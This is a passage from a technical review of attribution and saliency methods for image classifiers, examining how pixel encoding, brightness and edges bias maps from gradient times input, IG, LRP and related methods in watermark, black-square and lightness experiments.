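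$$M_i = \max\big(0,\; x_i R_i\big)$$

Multiplying by the pixel value removes black pixels when black is 0, and the cut-off can also remove dark grey ones. Suppose a dark grey square at 0.1 raises the class score because it is dark. Brightening it would lower the class score, so the gradient there is negative, and so is its product with the positive pixel value. Multiplication alone would only shrink the square's attribution scores, but the cut-off deletes them because they are negative. Brocki and Chung write the rule without the cut-off, and Kim, Seo and colleagues also show maps without it.

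Kim, Seo and colleagues had tested Rectified Gradients with a planted feature that did not matter. They covered the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with the same 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. The patch carries no information about the class, so they expected a good map to leave it blank. A smoothed version of Rectified Gradients gave it the lowest scores, and the standard version and DeepLIFT came close. Gradient times input ends with the same multiplication as Rectified Gradients but gave the patch noticeably higher scores, so the thresholds in Rectified Gradients probably explain the difference. Because a low score counts as success in this test, it can't show whether a method overlooks important features, which would require planting an object that does matter.

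### Black squares, sunglasses and grey owls

Brocki and Chung took 4,000 photographs from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet, and placed black squares on a random 2,000 of them. They trained a network with three convolutional layers to tell whether an image contained a square, and it reached 99.8% accuracy on test images. Rectified Gradients gave every pixel inside the square a score of exactly zero. When Brocki and Chung removed the method's final multiplication by the input but kept its thresholds, the maps highlighted the square.

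The zero attributions follow from the formula, so no experiment was needed to show them. The experiment adds a dark region that demonstrably matters, because the images were built so that the black square is the only thing the network has to find. The usual defence of the zeros, that black stands for "nothing there", is therefore false for these images.

Brocki and Chung's next example uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They trained it on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits with labels for attributes such as glasses. The network has no class score to explain, so they represented the concept "eyeglasses" as a vector in the space of codes and measured how similar each image's code was to that vector. They then used the gradient of this similarity in place of the gradient of a class score.

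For people in sunglasses, Rectified Gradients highlighted the areas around the lenses but not the lenses. Without the multiplication by pixel values, the lenses scored higher. Brocki and Chung also plotted each pixel's score against its value, averaged over the three colours, and the scores from Rectified Gradients shrank towards zero as the pixel values did. The example shows the bias on a natural dark object, but it is weaker evidence that the map is wrong. The concept also covers glasses with clear lenses, so the code could depend on the frames or on the contrast between glasses and skin. Nobody checked how much the similarity changes when only the lenses change.

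In the third example, a pixel value of 0 no longer means black. Brocki and Chung applied ResNet50, a standard classifier with 50 layers, to ImageNet photographs of great grey owls, and centred the pixel values so that middle grey was 0. Rectified Gradients suppressed the grey pixels, which cover much of an owl, and the modified method represented the birds better. The plots of score against pixel value show the same narrowing as before, but around middle grey. Rescaling the data therefore changes which shades are suppressed but doesn't remove the bias. Brocki and Chung picked owls because they are grey, so the example doesn't show how often the problem spoils a map in practice. It also doesn't show which parts of the owl the classifier used.

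### Edge against interior

A network can detect a black square in at least two ways. It can respond to flat black areas, which are rare in photographs, or to the square's straight edges and sharp corners. The accuracy of 99.8% proves that the network uses the square, but not which of these features it relies on. If it relies on the edges and corners, a map that leaves the middle of the square blank could be right.

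The modified method highlighted the square, so the backward signal reached pixels inside it and the output was sensitive to their values. This hints that the network used those pixels as evidence, but does not establish it. Brightening one pixel in the middle of a black square creates a small spot with its own edges, and a network that only looks for edges might react to that. Using another attribution map to settle the question is also slightly circular.

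Changing the images directly would be more convincing. One could repaint the inside of the square and leave a thin black outline, or keep the middle black and blur the boundary into the photograph, and record the network's output each time. Brocki and Chung report no such test, and their histograms do not separate the rim from the middle, because they compare all pixels inside the box with all pixels outside it. Kim, Seo and colleagues were more careful with their random patch, telling readers to look only at its inner 8 by 8 pixels because first-layer filters three pixels wide mix the rim with its surroundings.

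Even if the network uses only edges, though, it doesn't follow that the whole square should be blank. An edge has two sides. Let $x_b$ be a bright pixel just outside the square and $x_d$ a black pixel just inside it, and let a simple edge detector compute

$$f = x_b - x_d$$

With $x_b = 0.8$ and $x_d = 0$, the output is 0.8. The gradients are 1 and −1, so the detector depends equally on both pixels, but gradient times input gives 0.8 to the bright pixel and 0 to the black one. In the reversed encoding, the values are 0.2 and 1, and the same detector becomes $f = u_d - u_b$. Its output is still 0.8, but the black pixel now scores 1 and the bright pixel −0.2. Multiplying by the input therefore gives the larger score to whichever side of an edge is further from zero. Rectified Gradients gave zero to every pixel in Brocki and Chung's squares. The edge objection can explain the zeros in the middle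 of the squares, but not those on the rim, because an edge detector would have to use the rim pixels.

### Extending the claim to LRP

Brocki and Chung say that LRP suffers from the same bias, but they show scores only for Rectified Gradients and their modified version of it. They base the claim about LRP on the argument that LRP contains a similar multiplication.

The argument holds for the epsilon rule, which matches gradient times input in ReLU networks, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) also shows. It also holds for the alpha-beta rule, which gives no relevance to a black pixel coded as 0.

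But the claim is too broad for the whole LRP family, since the $w^2$ rule does not use pixel values and the box rule can favour dark pixels. Three maps all labelled "LRP" could show a planted black square as blank, neutral or bright, depending on the rule used for the lowest layer.

### Bright, dim and coloured objects in other benchmarks

Brocki and Chung concede that multiplying by the input might give cleaner maps when the target is bright, but they say that anyone who knows the target is bright should build that knowledge into the model. A benchmark that plants only bright objects may therefore make methods that multiply by the input look better than they are.

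In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021), for example, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar use black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. They control which combinations of objects go with which label to train networks that rely on known objects, and they verify this by testing each network on every combination. In one of the simplest tasks, the label depends only on whether the large box is present. They count a method as successful if more than half of its total score falls on the relevant object.

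In the simple tasks, gradient times input, IG, LRP and DeepLIFT passed on average, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation failed. If black is coded as 0, this ranking partly follows from the design. Gradient times input can't put any score on the black background, so its entire score falls on white objects, and it is bound to pass when the relevant box is the only object in the picture. The plain gradient can give scores to empty background where a white pixel would change the output. With black objects on a white background, gradient times input would put its entire score on the background and none on the object.

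The input factor can't explain the whole ranking, since Grad-CAM has no such factor and also passed on average. But other results from the same benchmark suggest that the plain background makes the maps look better than they are. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar expected this, and performance dropped when they replaced the background with random noise. With photographs of baseball stadiums behind the objects, every method's worst results fell well short of the threshold, even in the simple tasks. Photographs also add edges and clutter, so the loss of the zero-valued black pixels is not the only possible cause. In the paper's examples, IG highlighted nearly every white object, whether or not the network used it.

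A benchmark with dim objects produced a different ranking. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) planted two small round lesions in the images of one class and none in the other. They used either brain scans or cloud-like random patterns as backgrounds, with values from 0 to 1, and multiplied them by a lesion map. The lesions seem to be darker than their surroundings, because the paper uses the inverted lesion map as the correct answer, which implies that the map has lower values at the lesions. The paper gives the lesions an intensity of 30% but never calls them dark. The networks averaged 98.3% accuracy on the random patterns and 94.2% on the scans.

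On the two stricter measures of performance, the plain gradient scored relatively well with both backgrounds. The LRP rule equivalent to gradient times input did well on the brain scans but less well on the random patterns. The plain gradient was thus among the stronger methods with dim lesions, although it had been among the weakest with white objects on black. We would expect this if the ranking depends on the object's brightness, but the two studies also used different networks, images and measures.

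These lesions are a much milder test than a black square. They are dim but rarely black, so multiplying by the pixel value reduces their scores without erasing them, and a large gradient can offset the reduction. Multiplying the background by a lesion map also changes bright tissue more than dark tissue and leaves black tissue unchanged. Some lesion pixels therefore provide the network with much more evidence than others, but all of them count equally in the correct answer.

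In *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Tjoa and Guan (2020) drew coloured cells on three kinds of background, one of them dark. The ten classes differ in details such as a bar across the cell, the colour of its border or the number of its tails. The correct map marks these details strongly and the rest of the cell weakly. Most of the methods they compared left the inside of the cell almost blank, and many marked only the edges of its border. The plain gradient recovered the largest share of the correct region, but it also marked a halo around the cell.

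The cells in this benchmark are coloured, so its objects aren't simply dark or bright. One class has a red border with values of roughly 0.8 for red and 0.1 for green and blue, so its pixels are bright in the red channel and nearly black in the other two. The plain gradient gave positive scores in all three channels. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, gave negative scores in green and blue, which can cancel the red scores when the channels are added up.

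The blank interiors do not prove that the maps are wrong, because Tjoa and Guan chose which pixels should count, and a network can recognise a tailed cell from its outline. They suspected that deeper networks produce maps that concentrate more on edges, but found no clear trend in the scores when they added between one and eight layers to one of their networks.

Zhou and colleagues came closest to planting a dark feature without a sharp edge. They used photographs of similar bird species and five kinds of planted feature, one of which gradually dimmed the centre of the picture. Because the dimming has no sharp outline, a map can't succeed by tracing one. Over all five features, none of the five methods reliably put its score where the evidence was. The best, a version of SHAP that uses other photographs as its baseline, placed 69% of its score on the planted region when that region covered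 40% of the image, but its success depended heavily on the type of feature. Another feature was a watermark with three white letters and four black digits, but Zhou and colleagues scored its region as a whole, so their results don't compare dark and bright parts of the same object.

No published study seems to have repeated the black-square test with dark and bright versions of the same object. Such a study would plant identical squares in black, white and middle grey, train a network for each, and compare the maps under both encodings. The closest experiment is the watermark test by Clark and colleagues, which changed the encoding but kept the object the same. The watermark received substantially less importance when small numbers stood for bright shades.

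## Controlled changes of lightness and colour encoding

The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues goes back to a well-known success of attribution maps. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes a picture by the statistics of its small patches. Both were good at recognising horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. For some horse photographs, the LRP map of the deep network marked the horse and its rider, but the map of the Fisher-vector classifier concentrated on the lower left corner, which contained a small source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which nobody had noticed, and the Fisher-vector classifier had learned to recognise horses by it.

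Clark and colleagues doubt the usual conclusion that LRP revealed what the classifier had learned. That conclusion is based on two observations, that the map marked the tag and that the tag was associated with one class. But small, sharp letters might stand out on the map of any classifier, including one that doesn't use them.

Besides the map, Lapuschkin and colleagues had evidence from edited images. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher-vector classifier's decision became much weaker, while the deep network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse. These edits show that the classifier relied on the tag, but not that the map marked the tag for that reason. The deep network's map was different, which is some evidence for that explanation, but the two classifiers work so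 differently that their maps could differ for other reasons. Clark and colleagues set out to make a cleaner comparison by using the same kind of network throughout and changing only the role of the watermark in training.

### A light watermark and three kinds of training

They took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, with black at 0 and white at 1. Their watermark is a Q-shaped logo with some text, and it covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels in a picture, or about 12%. If $x$ is a pixel's original value and $w$ is the value of the watermark template there, between 0.2 and 0.4, the new value is

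$$x_{\text{new}} = 1 - w(1 - x)$$

The watermark brightens the area it covers, raising black pixels to between 0.6 and 0.8 and middle-grey ones to between 0.8 and 0.9, while white pixels stay white. It also adds sharp edges around the letters and shrinks differences in the fur underneath to 20–40% of their original size.

In the confounded setting, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had the watermark. In the balanced setting, half of the pictures of each animal had it, and in the unmanipulated setting none did. Clark and colleagues ran the experiment once with the watermark always near the top of the picture and once with it in random places. For each setting they trained 25 small convolutional networks, five on each of five random splits of the data.

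Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen picture of one class above a randomly chosen picture of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With randomly placed watermarks, the confounded networks reached 0.918 on pictures with the same link between watermark and class as in training, but only 0.793 on balanced pictures, which shows that they had learned to use the watermark. The balanced networks scored about 0.88 on every kind of test picture.

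Clark and colleagues then made maps of the same 1,440 test pictures with and without the watermark, using deconvolution, IG, GradientSHAP, LRP-epsilon and LRP-alpha-beta. GradientSHAP is a randomised relative of IG that samples points between a baseline and the picture and multiplies the gradients there by the difference between the two. For comparison, they added two maps that need no network. One was the raw picture, and the other was the output of a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that adds up a pixel's four direct neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself.

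Their measure is the relative importance on the watermark, or RIW:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i} a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is pixel $i$'s absolute score, averaged over red, green and blue, $W$ is the set of watermark pixels, $D_w$ is their number, and $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture. An RIW of 1 means the watermark's pixels have the same average score as the whole picture, and an RIW of 2 means their average is twice as high. For a clean picture, $W$ is the set of pixels the watermark would have covered.

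### How much the watermark raised the scores

The table gives the average RIW for cat pictures with the watermark in its fixed position. The first number in each pair is for pictures with the watermark and the second for the same pictures without it.

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | Unmanipulated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38, 1.06 | 1.36, 1.08 | 1.82, 1.24 |
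| IG | 1.89, 1.11 | 1.72, 1.03 | 2.44, 1.17 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87, 1.10 | 1.70, 1.03 | 2.38, 1.16 |
| LRP-epsilon | 1.97, 1.17 | 1.76, 1.08 | 2.32, 1.19 |
| LRP-alpha-beta | 2.11, 1.01 | 1.77, 0.99 | 3.18, 1.13 |
| Laplace filter (no network) | 1.79, 1.07 | 1.79, 1.07 | 1.79, 1.07 |
| Raw picture (no network) | 1.40, 0.97 | 1.40, 0.97 | 1.40, 0.97 |

After confounded training, IG assigned the watermark area about 13% of all importance in clean pictures and about 23% in watermarked ones. From such a map, a user would probably conclude, correctly, that the network relied on the watermark. But the scores were nearly the same for the balanced networks, for which the watermark had no association with the class, and highest for the networks trained without watermarks.

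Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in RIW each factor explains. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% (deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-epsilon). The difference between confounded and balanced training explained 2 or 3%. Comparisons with the unmanipulated networks gave larger values, up to 33% against balanced networks under deconvolution. All these effects were statistically significant, and every method gave the watermark slightly more importance after confounded training than after balanced training.

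The 3% figure understates the effect of training because it comes from an analysis that pools watermarked and clean pictures. The large gap between the two groups therefore counts as variance that training fails to explain. A rough estimate from the published means and standard errors is that, among watermarked pictures alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 9 to 19% of the variance, depending on the method. For LRP-alpha-beta on cat pictures, the rise from 1.77 to 2.11 is about one standard deviation. The maps did respond to what the networks had learned, but too weakly for someone with a single network and a few maps to tell a shortcut from a harmless watermark.

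Clark and colleagues considered whether something other than brightness or edges could explain the high scores in all three settings. One possibility was that the networks were using the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it to recover the fur underneath. This should have raised RIW in the confounded and balanced settings compared with the unmanipulated one, but the unmanipulated networks scored highest. Another was that an unfamiliar object might attract importance because the network never learned to deal with it. The high scores of the unmanipulated networks fit this idea, but novelty can't explain why the scores also rose in networks that had trained on thousands of watermarked pictures.

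Clark and colleagues also compared watermarks that were always at the top of the picture with randomly placed ones. When the position is fixed, the watermark's absence is informative too, so a map that followed informativeness should show a smaller gap between watermarked and clean pictures than it does with random placement. They found similar gaps in both versions.

In their discussion, they first write that these results rule out informativeness, suppression and novelty as explanations, but later that informativeness and novelty "cannot be *completely* dismissed". The later statement fits their numbers better.

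They also looked for the pattern that explained the most variation among the maps of all the watermarked pictures. The watermark was visible in this pattern for every method and every kind of training, and also for the raw pictures and the edge filter. This result is hard to interpret, because an area can stand out by varying unusually little. That must be part of the reason the watermark is visible for the raw pictures, since the watermark formula shrinks the differences between pictures wherever it applies.

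The pixel values can explain only part of the rise in RIW. In the raw cat pictures, the watermark raised the relative brightness of its area by 44%, from 0.97 to 1.40. If IG had multiplied unchanged gradients by these brighter values, its scores should have risen by roughly the same proportion. They rose by 70% after confounded training, 67% after balanced training and 109% after unmanipulated training. Scores for deconvolution, which doesn't multiply by the pixel value, also rose, by 26 to 47%. The watermark is both brighter than the fur and full of sharp edges, so the standard encoding can't separate the effect of brightness from that of edges.

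### Reversing the encoding

Clark and colleagues therefore repeated the watermark experiment with white at 0 and black at 1. The pictures look exactly the same, but the watermark now lowers the pixel values. With $u = 1 - x$ for the reversed value, the watermark formula becomes

$$u_{\text{new}} = w\,u$$

so each covered pixel keeps only 20–40% of its value. A method that weights pixels by their values should now give the watermark less importance, while a method that follows edges should still give it more.

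| Method | Effect of the watermark on RIW, black = 0 | Effect of the watermark on RIW, black = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | Rises | Rises |
| IG | Rises | Falls after confounded and balanced training, no visible change after unmanipulated training |
| GradientSHAP | Rises | Falls |
| LRP-epsilon | Rises | Falls |
| LRP-alpha-beta | Rises | Rises, though the paper is inconsistent about balanced training |
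| Laplace filter | Rises | Rises |
| Raw picture | Rises | Falls |

The paper's results and discussion sections are inconsistent about LRP-alpha-beta. The results section reports a rise in all three training settings, but the discussion mentions a rise only in the confounded and unmanipulated ones. The caption of the supplementary histograms supports the results section, because it says the two LRP variants behave in opposite ways in every setting, and LRP-epsilon fell in all three.

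The reversal for IG, GradientSHAP and LRP-epsilon follows from their formulas. All three measure pixel values from zero, which is white in the reversed encoding, and a light watermark moves dark fur towards white. Deconvolution does not multiply by the pixel value, and its scores for the watermark rose under both encodings.

LRP-alpha-beta is harder to explain, because it also multiplies by the pixel value at the lowest layer and so might be expected to behave like LRP-epsilon. However, the watermarked pixels have reduced but nonzero values, and the multiplication only determines how each first-layer unit divides its relevance among its own few pixels. The total can still rise if the higher layers send a lot of relevance to units near the letters' edges. Clark and colleagues suggest that LRP-alpha-beta and deconvolution respond mainly to edges and other prominent structures, but nobody has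 traced the relevance layer by layer to confirm this.

In the reversed encoding, the confounded networks scored 0.922 on confounded pictures and 0.782 on balanced ones, so they relied on the watermark about as heavily as before. Yet three of the five methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area in clean pictures. This is the most damaging result, because someone using those three methods to search for shortcuts could easily have missed the watermark.

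White became the baseline because Clark and colleagues reversed the pixel scale and kept the default of zeros, not because anyone chose it to mean "nothing there". This weakens a possible defence of IG, that these maps correctly explain how the picture differs from an all-white one because a pale watermark contributes little to that difference.

The result also makes "feature salience" a slightly misleading name for what Clark and colleagues found. The watermark is as salient to a human eye after the reversal as before it, but the size of its pixel values has changed. "Distance from zero" would describe the cause more precisely for IG, GradientSHAP and LRP-epsilon, while edges are the more likely cause for deconvolution and LRP-alpha-beta.

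Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the reversed pictures, so the networks' function may have changed along with the encoding. The similar AUROCs suggest that the networks were comparable but do not establish that they were the same. This hardly matters for IG, GradientSHAP and LRP-epsilon, because the formulas and the constant-shift experiment already give reason to expect the reversal. It matters more for LRP-alpha-beta, where the new networks might have developed stronger responses to the letters' edges. Changing a trained network's first layer to fit the reversed values and comparing its maps before and after would isolate the effect of the encoding without new training.

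### Darker and lighter versions of whole pictures

In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of entire pictures, not just a small area as in the watermark study. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and left out any that showed both. They stored each picture as hue, lightness and saturation (HLS), with all values between 0 and 1, and gave the networks these three channels instead of red, green and blue.

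To darken or lighten a picture, they reassigned its lightness values to follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has an average of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. (These parameters are unrelated to those in the LRP rule.) Normal pictures followed Beta(3,3), with an average lightness of 1/2, darkened pictures followed Beta(2,4), with an average of 1/3, and lightened pictures followed Beta(4,2), with an average of 2/3.

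This procedure largely avoids the loss of contrast that comes with multiplying all pixel values by a number below 1. Beta(2,4) and Beta(4,2) are mirror images with the same standard deviation of about 0.18, which is close to the value of about 0.19 for normal pictures. Local contrast can still change, because the procedure stretches some tones and compresses others, but a general loss of contrast can't explain a large difference between darkened and lightened pictures.

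In the confounded setting, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced setting, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. In the third setting, which corresponds to unmanipulated training, every picture had the normal distribution.

The confounded networks learned to use lightness. Their AUROC was 0.968 on confounded test pictures but only 0.643 on balanced ones. Some vehicles in the balanced pictures were dark and some animals were light, and for these, lightness suggested the wrong class. On normal pictures the AUROC was 0.870, presumably because lightness gave no clue to the class and the networks relied on other features. The networks from the other two settings scored between 0.875 and 0.898 on all three kinds of test pictures.

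The measure for this study is the relative importance on lightness, or RIL:

$$\mathrm{RIL} = \frac{\sum_i |a_i^L|}{\frac{1}{3}\sum_i \left(|a_i^H| + |a_i^L| + |a_i^S|\right)}$$

RIL is the total score of the lightness channel divided by the average total of the three channels. It is 1 if all three channels receive the same total and 3 if lightness receives the entire score.

A network that has learned to associate dark pictures with animals and light ones with vehicles should depend on lightness in both cases. A faithful map would probably give the lightness channel more importance in darkened and lightened pictures than in normal ones. Only deconvolution produced this pattern, and the differences were slight. The other four methods gave lightness less importance in darkened pictures and more in lightened ones, even though both changes were equally common in training and equally useful for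 distinguishing the classes.

The same four methods showed the same slope after balanced training and after training on normal pictures only. Deconvolution showed no noticeable differences in either case. Training had some influence on the slope, as the gap between dark and light pictures was wider after confounded training, especially for LRP-alpha-beta.

Multiplying by the pixel value would produce such a slope even if the network treated the darkened, normal and lightened pictures alike. Suppose the gradients have a size of 1 in all three channels, and hue and saturation both average 0.4. Gradient times input then gives an RIL of 0.88 for the darkened pictures, 1.15 for the normal ones and 1.36 for the lightened ones. Real gradients vary, so this example can't predict the exact values.

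The study can't establish that the methods neglect dark regions, because RIL adds up the scores of the whole picture before comparing channels. Two maps can have the same RIL even if one has all its lightness scores in the shadows and the other has them in the sky. To test for neglect of dark regions, a measure would have to compare the dark and bright parts of the same picture and account for how much the network used each.

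In the HLS format, hue is a position on a colour circle, so values near 0 and 1 stand for almost the same red. A method that multiplies by the value would give the first red almost no importance for its hue and could give the second a lot. Since hue is part of the denominator, a picture's RIL also depends on its colours. This makes the absolute level of RIL hard to interpret, but it shouldn't much affect the comparison between dark and light versions of the same picture, because Clark and colleagues left the hue unchanged.

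### Did the maps misrepresent the networks?

Clark and colleagues conclude that simple properties of the test pictures dominate the maps, "largely independent of the actual model". This is a claim about faithfulness, which their experiments only partly test. A faithful map should change with the picture if the network's output also changes. The presence of the watermark explains a large share of the variance, but this is not evidence against the maps until we know how strongly the networks reacted to the watermark.

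The watermark did affect the unmanipulated networks. With the watermark in its fixed position, their AUROC fell from 0.898 on clean pictures to 0.847 on confounded ones. Part of this drop could be a simple loss of information, since the watermark hides some of the animal. The watermark may also have shifted the output towards "cat". In the version with random positions, these networks scored 0.897 on clean pictures, 0.850 when the watermark was equally common in both classes, and 0.836 when it was mostly on dogs. A shift towards "cat" could explain the extra drop, because most of the watermarked pictures were then dogs. Some of the importance that the maps gave to the watermark may therefore have been justified, even though the networks had never learned anything about watermarks.

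The confounded networks, however, seemed to depend more on the watermark, since their AUROC fell by 12.5 points on balanced pictures with random watermark positions. Yet all five methods gave the watermark less importance in these networks than in the unmanipulated ones. This may not be a fault in the maps, because a drop in AUROC measures how much more often a network ranks pictures wrongly across a test set, rather than how far the watermark moved the output for a given picture.

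Clark and colleagues could have run a direct test, because they had 1,440 pictures in two versions that differed only in the watermark. They could have recorded how much each network's output changed between the versions and compared this with the watermark's importance on the map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar procedure as one way to measure faithfulness: removing the features with the highest scores and measuring how far the prediction drops.

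Clark and colleagues argue that such measures are unsuitable for judging whether a method can detect shortcuts, because a method can do well on them by highlighting suppressors. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to find shortcuts, but it leaves open whether a map that highlights the watermark in a balanced or unmanipulated network is wrong about that network. The reversed encoding is more informative on this question, because the confounded networks demonstrably relied on a watermark that three methods gave less importance.

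The earlier work by Lapuschkin and colleagues also contains evidence that maps can reflect changes in the network. They trained networks to play the Atari game Breakout and made LRP maps at different stages of training. They measured the importance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnels in the wall with the same kind of ratio as RIW: the average score of an object's pixels divided by the average over the whole frame. The ratios changed as the networks improved, and over six training runs the emphasis moved from controlling the ball to digging tunnels at the corners. Maps that only copied the picture would be unlikely to change in this way.

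Clark and colleagues point out that the important objects in Atari games contrast sharply with a uniform background, which helps them stand out on any map. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value keeps scores small where pixel values are close to zero. Among the remaining pixels, the scores still depend on the network's gradients, which can favour one bright object over another.

A finding about aeroplanes is harder to attribute to salience. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted large numbers of LRP maps into groups of similar ones, a technique they call Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), and found that their deep network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding that the software had added to make the picture square. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky, with no edges to attract attention. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had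 missed the network's reliance on padding when they looked through the maps by eye.

### Signs and groups of maps

Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which discarded the information about whether the watermark raised or lowered the class score. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show what this information can add. They put a watermark on portraits from CelebA and made it bold on most smiling faces and faint on most others. In the more extreme version, this held for 98% of the pictures in each class. The network learned little else, and its accuracy was 51.3%, close to chance, on test pictures where the watermark's boldness was not linked to smiling.

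Delzer and Bender's LRP maps keep the sign of the relevance. For one unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the map shows the mouth as evidence for "not smiling" and the watermark as evidence against it. This is much more informative than a bright patch over the watermark, because there would be no particular reason for a map that responded only to letters and edges to give the watermark the correct sign. However, the example is one of a few selected pictures, and Delzer and Bender, who were mainly interested in repairing networks, did not compare the maps with those of a network that had never learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues had such networks but lost the signs by averaging. Combining the two designs could show whether the watermark reliably gets the right sign in confounded networks and no consistent sign in balanced ones.

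Delzer and Bender also used SpRAy to sort pictures into those with and without the misleading feature. In one of their tasks, the network is meant to determine the brightness of a small red square but can rely on the brightness of the background instead. SpRAy produced usable groups for this task, but this doesn't establish that the relevance scores reflected which pictures the network had classified by their background. The scores would also fall into a light group and a dark group if they followed brightness whatever the network did. SpRAy failed to produce usable groups for several of the other tasks, and some of the successes required a long search for suitable settings, which would be hard for someone who didn't already know what to look for.

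### One small network and default settings

Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network, with three convolutional stages followed by two fully connected layers. They justify this choice by noting that such networks are widely used and resemble those in earlier studies of shortcuts. Still, an AUROC of about 0.9 for cats against dogs is modest, and larger networks pretrained on millions of photographs may depend less on simple brightness and edges. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), an earlier benchmark from the same group, compared three network architectures and found that their explanations could differ vastly, so results from one architecture may not hold for others. It also found that popular methods often did not perform significantly better than edge detectors or random maps, so the new results have some precedent.

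The use of default settings matters more for the question of dark regions. For LRP-alpha-beta, Clark and colleagues used the standard values of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ (written as $-1$ in their sign convention), as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done for networks trained on ImageNet. For the other methods, Clark and colleagues used their software library's defaults. They give two reasons for not searching for better settings. First, such a search usually needs images in which someone has already marked the correct answer, which are rarely available in practice. Second, it would build the expected answer into the method. An LRP rule tuned to highlight lesions marked by doctors, for example, might fail to reveal that a network was using something else.

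This is a good argument against tuning a method until its maps look right, but not every change of settings requires marked pictures. Keeping black as the baseline for IG in the reversed encoding only requires setting the baseline to 1 instead of 0. The box rule for LRP needs the lowest and highest possible pixel values, which are known in advance for any image format. Both changes would remove the dependence on which end of the scale is zero, and neither would require knowing where the watermark is. Since Clark and colleagues tested neither, their results apply to IG and LRP as commonly run and can't be extended to every version of them.

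The developers of LRP do not seem to have published a reply. Their closest statement appeared a month earlier, so it can't be a response. In *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) write that LRP has performed well at explaining individual predictions, "provided the method is used to its full potential". Lapuschkin co-wrote the paper, and one of the programs it presents is Zennit, which Clark and colleagues used to produce their LRP-alpha-beta maps. A reply based on this condition would have to specify which settings count as full potential, justify them independently of the desired result, and repeat the watermark experiment with them in both encodings.

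## Tests of whether the map follows the network

Clark and colleagues trained new networks for every condition, so a map could change because of the picture, the network or both. Other researchers have changed only one of the two, either by scrambling the network's weights or by brightening, darkening or covering part of the picture.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map of a trained network should change once the network has lost what it learned. They made a map, replaced trained weights with random numbers, and made the map again. In the main version, they randomised the weights in stages from the output down towards the pixels, which took 17 stages for Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. They also randomised individual layers on their own, and trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks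 had memorised over 95% of the training pictures.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed. Gradient times input and IG gave a mixed result. On their maps of one bird photograph, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation, and the absolute scores kept much of their ranking. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Strong and weak scores stayed in roughly the same places, but whether a pixel counted for or against the class no longer matched the original map.

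An attribution map can survive randomisation just because the method multiplies by the input. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied pictures by random numbers instead of gradients, and the structure of the picture dominated the product. Brocki and Chung also suggest that multiplying by the input explains why some maps survive randomisation.

Multiplying gradients by pixel values can make two networks' absolute maps correlate even when their gradients are unrelated. In a rough calculation, a white digit covers a fifth of a black picture, and each pixel's gradient is drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, independently for each of two networks. With black at 0, the absolute gradient-times-input maps have a correlation of about 0.58, because both are zero across the whole background. With white at 0, the correlation is 0.26. With values of −0.5 and 0.5, it is 0, because all pixel values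 then have the same magnitude. The signed maps are uncorrelated under all three encodings.

So the colour encoding can change how much the same method appears to depend on the network. A method can also pass the test and still neglect dark regions. A signed gradient-times-input map changes when the weights change, but if black is encoded as 0, its black pixels score zero both before and after.

The outlines of objects can also appear on the map when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny untrained network with one small filter, a ReLU at each position and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform area, these are all on or all off, but an edge produces a different pattern and so shows up on the map.

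### A different cause in the backward rules

Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the pixel value, so that multiplication can't explain why it failed. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) trace failures like this to the rules that pass the signal backwards through the network. Their clearest case is LRP-alpha-beta with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which passes relevance down only through positive contributions.

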